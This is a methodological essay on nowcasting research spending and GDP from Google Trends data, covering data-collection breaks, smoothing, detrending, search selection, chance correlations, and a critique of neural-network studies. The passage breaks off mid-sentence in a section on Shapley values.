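A jump caused by a change in data collection distorts year-on-year changes for twelve months. If a new method raises an index by 10% from January 2011, each month of 2011 is compared with a month measured the old way, so all twelve changes are too high. The distortion ends in January 2012, when both months in each comparison are measured the new way.

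Woloszko closes the gap by shifting the series. If an index is 50 in January 2010 and 60 in January 2011, the correction subtracts 10 from every value from January 2011 onwards. This sets growth in that January to zero, which prevents an extreme value but is arbitrary. If the new method added 11% and interest really grew by 8%, the shift deletes both. Since nobody knows the true growth in 2011 and 2016, the tracker gives no estimates for those years, and Woloszko leaves them out when measuring its accuracy. They make up about 12% of the data.

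The shift also depends on just two months. If each has a sampling error of 10%, the shift has an error of about 14%, which stays in every later value. Comparing the averages of the twelve months before and after the break would reduce the error to about 4%, but would still treat a year of real growth as part of the break. In either case the researcher should remove the jump before extracting a long-run trend, because a smoothing filter would spread it over neighbouring years.

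The 2022 change was harder to correct for. On 18 July 2022 Google switched its service for health researchers to what it called a more comprehensive sample, and applied the change to all data from 1 January. *Infodemiologists Beware* compares weekly data on 421 subjects in 30 countries, downloaded in June, with data for the same weeks downloaded four days after the switch. The median correlation between the two downloads was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 for the first months of 2022. Of the unusually large differences in 2022, 76% were increases, so a researcher could easily mistake the change for growing interest.

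If Google had raised every value by the same proportion, this correlation would have stayed high, because it depends only on the order of the values. The weekly pattern must have changed as well, and a shift like Woloszko's cannot correct that. Some of the drop may instead be because 2022 contributed only about twenty weeks, and a short period contains less real movement. The comparison also covers the health service rather than the public site, but the public charts have a mark at the same date.

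Woloszko's paper came out before this third break. Applying its rule to year-on-year changes from 2005 to 2025 would exclude three years out of 21, or 14%. All three breaks fall on 1 January, so no yearly average mixes two methods. Researchers should still look for changes that Google has not announced, such as the one Djorno and colleagues suspect behind the extra zeros in 2024. One way is to average the year-on-year changes of many unrelated searches. A sudden jump in that average is more likely to come from a change in Google's data collection than from a simultaneous change of interest in all those topics.

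### Smoothing without future data

Smoothing can reduce the noise that remains after averaging downloads, but many methods use data that a forecaster would not yet have had. For monthly values of 10, 20, 30, 20 and 10, a centred three-month average correctly puts the peak in the third month, but it needs the fourth month's value. An average of the current and two previous months needs no later data, but it gives 20 in the third month and 23.3 in the fourth, so the peak appears a month late.

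*Filtering and prediction of noisy and unstable signals* (Fenga, 2020) combines a forecasting model with a wavelet filter, which separates fast fluctuations from slow ones. Djorno and colleagues object that the filter uses the entire series, including values after the forecast date, so forecasts may be less accurate in practice than in tests. The same objection applies to a Hodrick–Prescott trend extracted once from all the data. The trend for 2015 then depends on searches from 2016 and later, so a pseudo-real-time test has to extract the trend again at every date, using only the data available by then.

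Djorno and colleagues use a smoothing spline, a flexible curve that balances closeness to the data against smoothness, much as the Hodrick–Prescott filter does. They choose the degree of smoothness that gives the smallest errors when the curve is fitted to a moving window of recent weeks and used to predict the next week. To clean a week's value, they fit the curve to a window ending in that week and keep the curve's last value. They smooth only the noisier series, 622 of 1,155.

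Smoothing matters less for yearly totals, because averaging twelve months already removes much of the noise. It is riskier when dividing a yearly total among months, because heavy smoothing removes the monthly movements needed to guide the division.

### Choosing how to detrend

Djorno and colleagues also use a statistical test to decide how to remove each trend. Some series return to a fixed line or curve after a disturbance, and the researcher can estimate that line and subtract it. In others, each disturbance shifts the level permanently. Such a series has a *unit root*, and the usual remedy is to use its changes from one period to the next. The augmented Dickey–Fuller test estimates

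$$x_t-x_{t-1}=a+b\,t+c\,t^2+\gamma\,x_{t-1}+\sum_{k=1}^{q}d_k\,(x_{t-k}-x_{t-k-1})+e_t,$$

where the sum covers the $q$ changes before the current one and $e_t$ is the error. If $\gamma$ is negative, a series that is above its usual path tends to fall back towards it. If $\gamma$ is zero, it has a unit root.

The researchers first run the unit-root test without linear or quadratic time terms. If it rejects a unit root, they leave the series alone. Otherwise they add a straight line, then a quadratic curve, and subtract the first one that leads to a rejection. If neither does, they difference the series. They estimate each line or curve on the training years only. On average, the fitted trends accounted for 77% of the variation before detrending and 11% afterwards. In a few series, detrending created a trend, because the line fitted to the training years did not continue beyond them.

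This procedure works best with long series. Weekly data since 2004 provide over a thousand observations, but a yearly R&D series has about twenty. With so few, the test often fails to reject a unit root even when there is none, so the researcher would difference the series by default.

### A test on influenza

Djorno and colleagues tested their cleaning method by forecasting weekly flu hospital admissions in the United States one week ahead, over 80 weeks between October 2022 and April 2024. Their benchmark used only past admissions. They added search data at different stages of cleaning and divided each model's mean squared error by the benchmark's, so a ratio below 1 means the search data improved the forecast.

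| Search data added | United States | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Rare searches grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data increased the forecasts' squared error by 54% nationally and 22% for the states, while fully cleaned data reduced it by 58% and 24%. With the cleaned data, the typical error shrank by less, about 35% nationally and 13% for the states.

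Most of the improvement came from grouping rare searches. Detrending, the last step, reduced the error by only 0.03 in both columns, and the researchers did not test it alone. The comparison with raw data is somewhat unfair because they picked the raw series most correlated with past admissions from a much larger pool, where some noisy series will correlate well by chance. The national result is also less certain than it looks. One significance test found no reliable difference in average error between the benchmark and the cleaned model (p = 0.37), while another found a small one (p = 0.044). The evidence for the states is stronger, but the test treats 4,080 state-weeks as independent observations even though flu waves hit many states at once.

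Detrending is also easy for flu. The model predicts weekly changes in admissions, and a slow drift in searches over twenty years does not help predict those.

### The dilemma for a yearly target

Most of the variation in R&D spending is a slow trend. A straight line accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the five US totals from 2019 to 2023 and is never off by more than about $20 billion a year. Part of that error comes from the change in how firms reported their spending in 2023. If a researcher removes the trend from both the spending and search series, the model has to explain small deviations, some of which have nothing to do with research. It also has few data points, since the 18 yearly totals from 2004 to 2021 give only 17 growth rates, or 15 once 2011 and 2016 are excluded.

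Keeping the trend can also mislead, because any two series that drift steadily will appear related. Suppose the index for science falls by 5 points a year from 2004 to 2012 while research spending rises by $20 billion a year. A regression on those years fits perfectly and associates each lost point with another $4 billion of spending. Then the growth in total searches slows, the index levels off, and the model predicts that spending will stop growing too. If spending instead keeps rising at the same rate, the estimate is $100 billion too low five years later.

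A compromise is to estimate the common trend from a broad set of unrelated searches and subtract it from the searches about research. This removes most of the effect of growing total searches while keeping any long-run change in interest in research relative to other subjects. It does not correct for the changing mix of users, and the remaining trend could still match spending by coincidence.

Aboutorabi averages each topic over the twelve months of a year to "reduce the monthly variability and emphasize long-term trends", and describes no step that removes the common trend or corrects for breaks in data collection. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore come from gradual changes in Google's user base. Retraining the model with the calendar year in place of all the search data would test this. If the errors were about the same, the search data would add little information beyond the year.

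## Choosing which searches to use

Cleaning the index does not help if the searches are unrelated to the target. The researcher must decide which subjects to include, and whether to request each one as a search term, a topic or a category.

### Terms, topics and categories

A search term matches particular words, regardless of what the person meant. Woloszko notes that "apple" mixes searches for the fruit and the company. Kohns and Bhattacharjee (2022), in *Nowcasting Growth using Google Trends Data*, warn that "jobs" may include people looking for Steve Jobs. Terms also depend on language. Few people in Japan search for "research grant" in English, and a translation may have a broader or narrower meaning.

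Topics avoid much of this trouble. Google groups searches by meaning, based partly on which results people click, so the topic "Apple (company)" leaves out the fruit and includes "ipad" and "macbook". In Spain, the topic "economic crisis" includes "crisis economica". Topics also cover misspellings and acronyms, and according to Google training material cited by Djorno and colleagues, they are generally more reliable than terms. Kohns and Bhattacharjee found much less variation between downloads with topics and categories, as one would expect from series that combine many searches.

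Categories are broader still. Google has about 1,200 of them, arranged in five levels. An algorithm assigns each search to one or more categories according to probability. The category "Autos & Vehicles" covers all searches about cars, whereas a researcher using search terms would have to list every make and model.

Nobody outside Google knows exactly what its topics and categories contain, so a researcher who doesn't look into them can mistake a regional series for a national one. Woloszko found that in Canada the topic "unemployment benefits" consists mostly of French keywords and therefore describes Québec's labour market better than the whole country's.

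Narrower search categories are not necessarily better. Bantis, Clements and Urquhart (2023), in *Forecasting GDP growth rates in the United States and Brazil using Google Trends*, added search data to models that already used standard economic indicators. Google's main categories improved the estimates, but splitting them into subcategories did not help.

### Choosing by theory

Aboutorabi chose search terms using the literature on "systems of innovation", which studies how firms, universities and governments produce new technology together. Aboutorabi listed the actors involved in research and gave each one search terms, sixteen in all. For example, firms have "R&D expenditure" and "product development", universities have "research grant", patent attorneys have "patent registration" and tax authorities have "R&D tax credit". Aboutorabi then looked up the topics that Google Trends relates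 to each term, which produced the 57 topics that the model uses. "R&D expenditure" leads to "Research and development", "Innovation", "Technology" and "Patents", among others.

The sixteen terms came from theory, but Google's algorithm generated the candidate topics. Some of these topics are much broader than the original terms. For example, most people whose searches fall under "Technology" probably have no connection with a research budget.

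A theory about actors can also justify almost any search term. Aboutorabi's first list had eleven kinds of actor and nearly ninety terms, including "credit score", "networking" and "interest rate". The final list is far more sensible, but the paper gives no rule for how the first list became the final one. If Aboutorabi dropped terms because they predicted spending badly, the choice was partly data-driven, and tests on the same years would overstate accuracy.

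Woloszko chose 215 categories and 33 topics for the OECD Weekly Tracker by judgement, citing earlier work in which judgement did better than automatic selection. The link to the target is more direct here because people often look up cars, hotels and restaurants before spending money on them, and consumption is a large part of GDP. The list also includes searches that suggest economic anxiety, such as "economic crisis", and poverty, such as "food bank".

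Using many searches protects the tracker if one of them becomes unreliable. Woloszko cites Google's attempt to track influenza from searches, which began in 2009, as a cautionary example. News coverage of big outbreaks later prompted searches unrelated to the spread of the virus.

But a long list of searches requires a lot of data. The tracker had 2,806 observations, about eleven for each of its 248 searches. Eight countries with 18 yearly totals each would give Aboutorabi at most 144 observations, or two and a half for each topic, and gaps in Switzerland's data reduce that further.

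### Choosing by data

The simplest data-driven method is to correlate the target with every available search and keep the best matches. Google offered a tool for this, Google Correlate, but according to Kohns and Bhattacharjee, Google stopped updating its data in 2017.

A plain correlation does not show whether a search adds anything to what the forecaster already knows. To test this, Ferrara and Simoni (2020), in *When are Google data useful to nowcast GDP?*, regressed GDP growth on industrial production, an opinion survey and one search series at a time. They had 296 search series for each of the six countries they used for the euro area, or 1,776 in total. They kept a series only if its t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error, was large enough, whether positive or negative.

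The second step is to fit one model with all the surviving series. Because there may still be too many for ordinary regression, Ferrara and Simoni use ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t-\beta' x_t)^2+\alpha\sum_j \beta_j^2.$$

The second sum penalises large coefficients, so the model spreads small weights over many searches. A larger $\alpha$ shrinks them more.

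Ferrara and Simoni describe their threshold as the share of false positives they will tolerate, and try values from 20% down to 0.5%. The true share is twice as high because they take the cutoff from one tail of the normal distribution, but a series can pass with a large positive or negative t-statistic. At their 5% setting, about 10% of unrelated series would pass, or about 178 if all 1,776 were unrelated.

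Their estimates for 2014–2016 and 2017–2018 improved when they selected series first. In the recession of 2008–2009, a ridge model with all the search data and no official indicators did better in almost every week of the quarter. This is likely in part because the model for early 2008 was fitted to only about eleven quarters, all before the recession, so searches that matter only in a crisis would have looked useless. A yearly research series doesn't have many more observations than that.

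Bantis and colleagues used the LASSO and related methods. The LASSO replaces $\beta_j^2$ in the penalty with $|\beta_j|$, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so selects variables as it fits. To avoid using information from the future, they either selected variables using only data up to 2014 or kept switching to whichever method had done best over the previous four quarters. Selection helped mainly with forecasts one quarter ahead, and it helped less as more data arrived.

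Kohns and Bhattacharjee use Bayesian methods, which produce a probability that each search belongs in the model. In their "spike-and-slab" version, each coefficient comes from one of two distributions:

$$\beta_j\sim\begin{cases}N(0,\delta_j^2) & \text{with probability }\pi\\ N(0,c\,\delta_j^2) & \text{with probability }1-\pi,\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is tiny. The second distribution, the spike, forces the coefficient almost to zero. After fitting, the probability that a coefficient came from the first one, the slab, is the search's *inclusion probability*. For US GDP growth, the searches with the highest probabilities concerned business news, which rose when growth fell, and investing, which rose with it.

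A relevant search can have a low inclusion probability, because when two searches move together, the spike-and-slab model tends to keep one and drop the other. Kohns and Bhattacharjee also tried a "horseshoe" prior, which shrinks coefficients toward zero but can leave a few large ones almost unchanged. It spread the probability over similar searches, and before the pandemic its errors were 7–25% smaller. Their data covered at least 45 quarters of GDP. With 18 yearly totals, the inclusion probabilities would depend much more on prior assumptions.

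### How many searches fit by chance

Suppose a researcher has 18 yearly totals and 1,000 candidate searches, none of which has anything to do with the target. To judge a correlation $r$ from $n$ observations, one converts it to

$$t=r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}.$$

With 18 observations, an unrelated series without a trend has a 5% chance of a correlation beyond ±0.47 ($t$ beyond ±2.12) and a 0.1% chance of one beyond ±0.71 ($t$ beyond ±4.02). So about 50 of the 1,000 useless searches will have correlations beyond ±0.47, and typically one will be beyond ±0.71. The next table repeats the calculation for a monthly target since 2004 and for a series as sparse as Swiss research spending.

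| Observations | Correlation that about 50 of 1,000 unrelated searches exceed | Correlation that about one exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 240 (monthly, 20 years) | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 18 (yearly) | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 7 (Switzerland, roughly) | 0.75 | 0.95 |

With seven observations and a long enough list of candidate searches, chance alone will produce a correlation of 0.95. A stricter threshold would remove most false matches, though it would also exclude many searches with a real but loose connection to research. With 18 observations, keeping the chance of even one false match among 1,000 candidates to 5% would require a correlation of about 0.81.

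Trends make the problem far worse, because the calculation assumes that each year's value is independent of the others. A straight line accounts for 98.5% of the variation in recent US research totals. If a line also accounts for half of the variation in a search index, and the deviations from the two lines are unrelated, the two series will have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.985}\times\sqrt{0.5}=0.70$. If 300 of the 1,000 candidates have trends that strong, about 300 will come close to the correlation that only one should reach by chance. Correlating growth rates avoids this, but the data are fewer and noisier.

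Pooling countries adds less evidence than the same number of independent observations would. Research spending has risen in most countries, and Google's user base has changed in similar ways in many of them, so eight countries that share both trends provide little more evidence than one.

These calculations apply most obviously to data-driven selection, but they also apply when researchers choose topics by judgement. Among 57 unrelated topics without trends, about three would have correlations above 0.47 with the target. Researchers who revise their list by hand after seeing the results are also searching for the best match.

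### Placebo searches

Running the whole procedure on searches that should be irrelevant is a good way to find out how well chance would do. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, did this for a well-known claim by Preis and colleagues that Google searches predict the stock market. Preis and colleagues' strategy was to buy the Dow Jones index after searches for a word had fallen below their recent average and sell it after they had risen above it. Their words came largely from the *Financial Times*. The best was "debt", with a t-statistic of 2.3, and they had a plausible explanation for why it worked. They did not give the same attention to the second best, "color", which had a t-statistic of 2.2.

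Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed applied the same strategy to the names of 200 illnesses, 100 classic cars and 100 arcade games, using a ten-week average and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. These are the three highest t-statistics in each group.

| Group | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade games | Moon Patrol, 2.7 | Crystal Castles, 2.4 | Street Fighter, 2.3 |
| Illnesses | bone cancer, 2.4 | gout, 2.2 | alopecia, 2.2 |
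| Classic cars | Shelby GT 500, 2.4 | Alfa Romeo Spider, 1.7 | Iso Grifo, 1.7 |
| Financial words | investment, 2.0 | Nasdaq, 2.0 | bonds, 1.9 |

Among 400 irrelevant keywords, about 20 should have t-statistics beyond ±1.96 by chance, so none of these results is surprising. "Debt" was not even in the top three of its own group. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed also point out that the words came from newspapers published up to 2011, but the strategy used them to trade from 2004, when a trader did not know that debt would become important. Estimates of research spending could have the same flaw if someone picked "large language model" in 2026 and tested it on data from 2015.

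The two researchers then ran a more sophisticated trading system. They found nothing it could exploit in any of the four groups, but it made money with other keywords and assets, so they concluded that search data contain some predictive information. This evidence is weaker than the placebo test because they called the result preliminary and did not say which other keywords or assets they had used.

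The same check would work for research spending. The researcher draws, say, 100 sets of 57 topics about cooking, football or gardening, trains the same model on each set, and compares their errors with the error from the research topics. If 30 of the 100 placebo sets do as well, the research topics have probably added little. The placebo topics should be about as popular as the real ones, or they may do worse because their data are noisier. They also share Google's changing user base, so the test would show how much of the model's accuracy comes from that. Aboutorabi's comparisons vary the type of input, such as search data, past spending or economic indicators, but not the subjects of the searches.

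### Who is searching

Even well-chosen searches describe only the people who use Google. Hölzl, Keusch and Sajons (2025) reviewed 360 studies in *The (mis)use of Google Trends data in the social sciences* and list generalisability as one of the substantial problems with such data. Bantis and colleagues chose Brazil as their emerging economy partly because Google had 97% of the search market there and about 70% of people were online. They rejected China and Russia because Google is not the main search engine there, and India and South Africa because fewer than half of the people used the internet.

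Woloszko also left China and Saudi Arabia out of the OECD tracker because the relation between searches and the economy seemed different there. Google cut back its operations in mainland China in 2010 after disputes over censorship, and most people there use local search engines such as Baidu. The few who still reach Google are unlikely to be typical. Aboutorabi kept China in the sample, as well as Japan, where Google competes with Yahoo!, and South Korea, where it competes with Naver. Aboutorabi lists all three as possible sources of error. China matters a great deal because it is one of the world's largest research spenders, and a simple check would be to retrain the model without it.

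A smaller market share is not necessarily a problem if it is stable. If 30% of South Koreans always use Naver, Google's index will still rise and fall with interest in research as long as Naver and Google users change their interests together. But switching engines can distort the index. If university staff move to Naver while teenagers stay with Google, the index for research grants falls even though nobody has lost interest in them.

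It is less clear whether searches by the people who set research budgets can be detected in search data. A board can raise its research budget without searching for anything. According to the European Commission's *The 2025 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (2025), the 2,000 companies that invest most in research account for over 90% of business R&D worldwide. If ten managers at each of them searched for something about research funding five times a month, they would make 100,000 searches a month, or about three in every million if Google handles a billion searches a day.

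Any relation between searches and companies' research spending must therefore be indirect. When companies expand their laboratories, more people may search for research jobs, suppliers and patent attorneys. Small firms are more likely than large ones to look up tax credits or grants, but they account for little of the spending. Many other searches about research probably come from students, whose numbers and deadlines have little to do with company budgets.

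Searches also differ in when they happen relative to the spending. People look for grants before they spend the money, and for patent attorneys after they have something to patent. Aboutorabi rejects patent filings as an indicator because they come at least a year after the spending, but includes "patent registration" among the search terms, which people presumably look up at about the time they file. These differences may not matter much for yearly totals, which change slowly, but they could easily put spending in the wrong months.

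For large companies, published accounts are a more direct source on research spending than searches. OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in 2021, that follows the world's largest research spenders through their annual and quarterly reports. Only some countries require companies to disclose research spending, and most small firms are exempt. The accounts also usually give a worldwide total, not a figure for each country. But they record actual spending, so a forecaster should check whether searches improve an estimate that already uses the accounts.

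## Training a neural network on yearly figures

A linear regression gives each search a fixed weight, so one more point on the index always changes the estimate by the same amount. In a neural network, that amount can vary. Aboutorabi used one to relate 57 search topics to research spending in a study with Gaétan de Rassenfosse, and Woloszko used one for the OECD Weekly Tracker. Both networks have tens of thousands of parameters. The tracker had 2,806 observations to fit them, and the research study had just over a hundred.

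### How a feed-forward network works

A feed-forward network passes its inputs in one direction through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Both studies use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer turns its inputs $x$ into $h=\max(0,\,Wx+b)$, where $W$ contains the weights and $b$ the constants. The next layer does the same with $h$, and the final layer adds up its inputs.

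Here is an invented network with one layer of two units. Its inputs are past spending, $x_1$, and a search index, $x_2$, both standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1+x_2-1),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,-x_1+0.5x_2-0.5),\quad \hat y=100+20h_1+30h_2$$

If $x_1$ is 0.5 and $x_2$ is 1, then $h_1=1$, $h_2=0$ and the estimate is $120 billion. With $x_1$ still at 0.5, raising the search index from −1 to 0 has no effect, raising it from 0 to 1 adds $20 billion, and raising it from 2 to 3 adds $35 billion. The effect also depends on past spending. If $x_1$ is 0, the search index has no effect until it passes 1.

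Training sets the weights. Suppose the official total is 130, so the estimate of 120 has a squared error of 100. The slope of that error with respect to the weight of 20 on $h_1$ is $2\times(120-130)\times 1=-20$, so increasing the weight reduces the error. With a step size of 0.01, the weight rises to 20.2 and the estimate to 120.2. Gradient descent adjusts every weight this way at once and goes through the data many times. It starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data usually produce different estimates.

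### The inputs of the research-spending model

Aboutorabi's target is a country's yearly research spending in billions of 2015 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. The eight countries are Switzerland, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, South Korea, China, Japan and Canada. The full model has 266 inputs.

| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| Spending in each of the three previous years, with a marker for missing values | 6 |
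| Average search index for 57 topics in each of the three previous years | 171 |
| Average search index for each topic so far this year | 57 |
| GDP per person, unemployment, population, inflation, exports and imports in each of the three previous years | 18 |
| Month indicators | 12 |
| Country code | 2 |

A month indicator is 1 in its own month and 0 in the others. The country code is a pair of numbers that training adjusts along with the weights, so countries with similar relations between inputs and spending can end up with similar codes. When the inputs include only searches, the code also has to reflect the country's size, because an index from 0 to 100 does not show whether a country spends $20 billion or $700 billion. The codes may therefore reflect size more than anything about research.

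For month $m$, the year-to-date average of a topic covers only the months before it:

$$\bar s_m=\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}s_k\;\text{ for }m=2,\dots,12,\qquad \bar s_1=0.$$

In January there are no earlier months, so Aboutorabi sets the value to 0. A topic that scores 50 every month gets 0 in January and 50 from February on. A topic so rare that Google withheld its score would also get 0. The January indicator lets the network tell the two cases apart, but it has to learn this from very little data. An average over the previous twelve months would avoid the problem and also cover each season once.

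The year-to-date average is also much noisier early in the year, because February's value comes from one month of searches and December's from eleven. February's sampling error is about 3.3 times as large, yet the network applies the same weights to both. The model never uses December's searches to estimate their own year, so someone estimating 2025 spending in December 2026 can use only eleven of the twelve months available.

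The inputs for a given month also do not match what a forecaster would have had then. The June inputs include searches up to May and the previous year's spending total, which is not available until the following March.

The economic variables stop at the previous year, although their source, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), also publishes estimates for the current year. The searches are the only input with information about the year being estimated, so comparing them with the economic data favours the searches.

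### Layers, stopping and averaging

The network has three hidden layers, of 200, 20 and 20 units, and a single output. With all 266 inputs, the first layer alone has $266\times200+200=53,400$ weights and constants, and the whole network has about 58,000. Few yearly totals are available to fit them. The model needs searches from the three previous years, and Google's data start in 2004, so the first year it can estimate is 2007. If the sample ends in 2021, as the study's monthly estimates do, seven countries have at most 15 totals each and Switzerland has six, or at most 111 in all.

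Aboutorabi defends the size of the network by citing work on "double descent", the finding that models with far more weights than observations can still predict new data well. But that work mostly concerns new data that resemble the training data. Research spending keeps reaching new highs, so a forecaster usually needs an estimate outside the range of past totals. Aboutorabi also describes the first layer as larger than the list of inputs, as earlier work recommends, but this is not true for three of the study's seven input sets, which each have more than 200 inputs.

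Several techniques limit overfitting, which means fitting accidents in the training data. The training algorithm, AdamW, shrinks the weights a little at every step. Early stopping ends training when the error on data set aside for validation stops improving. For example, if the validation error is 9, 7, 6, 6.5 and 7 after successive passes, and the researcher allows two passes without improvement, training ends after the fifth. Aboutorabi used early stopping only in some scenarios and does not give the number of passes allowed. The network also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each hidden layer to make training more stable.

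Aboutorabi trains ten networks from different random weights and averages their estimates. Suppose the random start causes a typical error of 3% and the shortage of data causes another 4% that all the networks share. One network then has a typical error of 5%. Averaging ten reduces the random part to 0.9% and the total to 4.1%, and averaging more cannot bring the total below 4%.

### Seven sets of inputs

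Aboutorabi trained the same kind of network on seven sets of inputs to find out which inputs help. Every set includes the country code and the month indicators.

| Set | Past spending | Economic variables | Past years' searches | This year's searches | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LagRD | Yes | No | No | No | 20 |
| Macros | Yes | Yes | No | No | 38 |
| AGT | No | No | Yes | No | 185 |
| MGT | No | No | Yes | Yes | 242 |
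| AGTwRD | Yes | No | Yes | No | 191 |
| MGTwRD | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 248 |
| AllVar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 266 |

Estimates from annual Google Trends data (AGT) had the lowest average errors, but they use no searches from the year being estimated. An estimate for 2025 would use searches from 2022, 2023 and 2024, so a researcher could have made it on 1 January 2025. The low errors are therefore not evidence that up-to-date searches improve the estimate, which is the usual reason for using search data.

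### One total, twelve rows

Aboutorabi's model has monthly inputs but a yearly target, so each yearly total appears in twelve rows of data. The 2015 rows for one country and one topic could look like this, with invented numbers and most inputs left out.

| Row | 2014 spending | Average searches in 2014 | Searches so far in 2015 | Target: 2015 spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 97 | 48 | 0 | 100 |
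| February | 97 | 48 | 52 | 100 |
| June | 97 | 48 | 50 | 100 |
| December | 97 | 48 | 49 | 100 |

The twelve rows for 2015 contain only one fact about spending, that it was 100 that year. Turning the 111 yearly totals into 1,332 rows still leaves only 111 spending values to learn from. In LagRD, Macros, AGT and AGTwRD, the rows for a year are identical except for the month indicator. In the other three sets, the extra rows have some use because they train the network to make estimates from an incomplete year of searches.

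Counting repeated rows as separate observations makes weak evidence look strong. If a researcher copies each of 18 yearly totals, with its matching search average, twelve times, the software counts 216 observations, and the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level falls from ±0.47 to ±0.13. A correlation of 0.2 would then look significant, although the copies add no information.

### How a random split leaks the answer

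The repeated rows cause a worse problem if the researcher picks test rows at random. If 20% of the rows go into the test set, a typical test row has about nine of the other eleven rows for its country and year in the training set, all with the same total. The chance that none of them is there is about one in 50 million. Copying the total from the training row with the most similar inputs would give almost perfect test results but be useless for a new year. A network with 58,000 weights can memorise the totals in much the same way, because the 171 past search averages form a different pattern for every country and year.

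Keeping the twelve rows together fixes this. But if the researcher picks whole years at random, the years on both sides of a test year are in the training set 64% of the time, which makes the test too easy. Splitting by date avoids this, for example by training on 2007–2016, using 2017–2018 to decide when to stop training, and testing on 2019–2021. This split gives 73 totals for training, 15 for validation and 23 for the test. The averages and standard deviations used to standardise the inputs should come from the training years only.

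If the validation data contain copies of training rows, the validation error keeps falling as the network memorises the yearly totals, and early stopping fails to detect the overfitting.

Aboutorabi calls the study's predictions out-of-sample and mentions training and validation sets, but does not explain how the data were divided or whether a year's twelve rows were kept in the same set. The paper links to its code on GitHub, where readers can check. A leak between the training and validation data would help input sets with many search variables, such as AGT, more than LagRD, in which only past spending can identify a year. The input sets therefore rank as one would expect from a random split. This does not prove a leak, since search averages that drift slowly over the years could also help the network estimate a rising total. Aboutorabi also warns that AGT's performance signals overfitting.

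The Swiss inputs contain information from later surveys, a leak that even a split by date would not prevent. Aboutorabi fills gaps in past spending by linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the surveys before and after the gap. If Switzerland spent 20 in 2019 and 24 in 2021, the missing 2020 value becomes 22. When the network estimates 2021, its inputs include 20 for 2019 and 22 for 2020, and continuing the line gives exactly 24. The same calculation works after the older four-year gaps. A real forecast has no later survey to draw the line to, so the network would do worse than in the test. The paper excludes filled-in values as targets, but this does not remove the leak, because the filled-in values are still used as inputs. Filling gaps with the last published total would remove it.

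### The OECD network

Woloszko trained the OECD network on quarterly GDP growth, with one row for each of 46 countries in each of 61 quarters, or 2,806 observations. Each row pairs a quarter's search averages with that quarter's GDP figure, so no target is repeated. The inputs are searches and an indicator for each country. Woloszko left out past GDP because the same network later produces weekly estimates, and a figure that changes once a quarter adds no weekly detail.

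The paper is inconsistent about the network's size. The hidden layers have 100 and 20 units in the main text, but 300 and 10 in the annex and its printed code. With the 263 variables the paper reports, the network would have about 28,000 weights in the first case and 82,000 in the second. The number of variables is also unclear, because the 215 categories and 33 topics add up to 248, or 294 with the 46 country indicators. Anyone rebuilding the tracker should try both network sizes, though the code is probably closer to what Woloszko ran.

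Woloszko averaged five networks and adjusted the settings by hand until the fit was reasonable, deliberately avoiding an automated search for the best ones. Someone who tries hundreds of settings on the same validation data will find one that does well by luck. Adjusting by hand reduces this risk but does not remove it. Aboutorabi also tried several layer shapes and numbers of past years but does not report which data the choice was based on. If it was the test data, the reported errors are too low.

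The tracker's tests go through the quarters in order. To estimate growth in a second quarter, Woloszko trains the network on GDP up to the first quarter and then gives it searches up to June. He sets aside 10% of the training observations for early stopping, and the software used in the printed code picks them at random. These observations are easier to predict than a new quarter, because year-on-year growth in neighbouring quarters covers mostly the same months. Training may therefore continue too long, but the network still trains only on GDP from before the quarter being tested.

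### Pooling countries

Both studies train one network on all countries together. A separate model for each country in the tracker would have 248 search variables and only 61 quarters. Pooling makes the estimates more stable but assumes that countries are somewhat alike. Statisticians describe this as a trade of bias for variance, because the expected squared error of an estimated effect is

$$\text{expected squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

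Suppose a one-point rise in a search index is associated with 0.5 points more GDP growth in Switzerland and 0.4 points more on average across all countries. An estimate from Swiss data alone is right on average but has a standard error of 0.3. If the countries' errors are independent, pooling 46 countries reduces the standard error to about 0.04 but introduces a bias of 0.1, so the typical error is 0.11. With eight countries, the typical error is 0.15. But if the true Swiss effect were 0.9, the bias would be 0.5, and the estimate from Swiss data alone would be more accurate.

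A network can also learn different effects for different countries. For example, a unit can compute $\max(0,\,s+2-5D)$, where $s$ is a standardised search index and $D$ is 1 for Switzerland and 0 elsewhere. In other countries the unit responds to almost every change in the index. In Switzerland it stays at zero unless $s$ exceeds 3, which is very rare, so the search has almost no effect there through this unit. Woloszko argues that with enough units in a layer, the network can capture such differences for every search and country. But it needs data to learn them, and each difference it learns reduces the stability gained by pooling.

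*Nowcasting with panels and alternative data* (Woloszko, 2024), the tracker's published version, presents pooling many countries as a way to make up for the short history of search data. *Panel Machine Learning with Mixed-Frequency Data* also supports pooling. It compares methods for estimating the budgets of US states and finds that networks with learned codes did best, especially when the states were pooled. The gains were largest for volatile series such as spending and deficits. States are easier to pool than countries like China and Switzerland because they share a currency, a federal government and many institutions.

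### What Shapley values explain

Because a network's weights are hard to interpret, both studies use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the inputs and the payoff is the estimate minus the average estimate. Suppose the average estimate is 100, and the estimate would be 110 with only searches known, 130 with only past spending known, and 150 with both. Searches add 10 if they come first and 20 if they come second, so their Shapley value is the mean of the two, 15. Past spending adds 30 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its value is 35. The two values add up to the full difference of 50.

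With $n$ inputs, the value of input $j$ is

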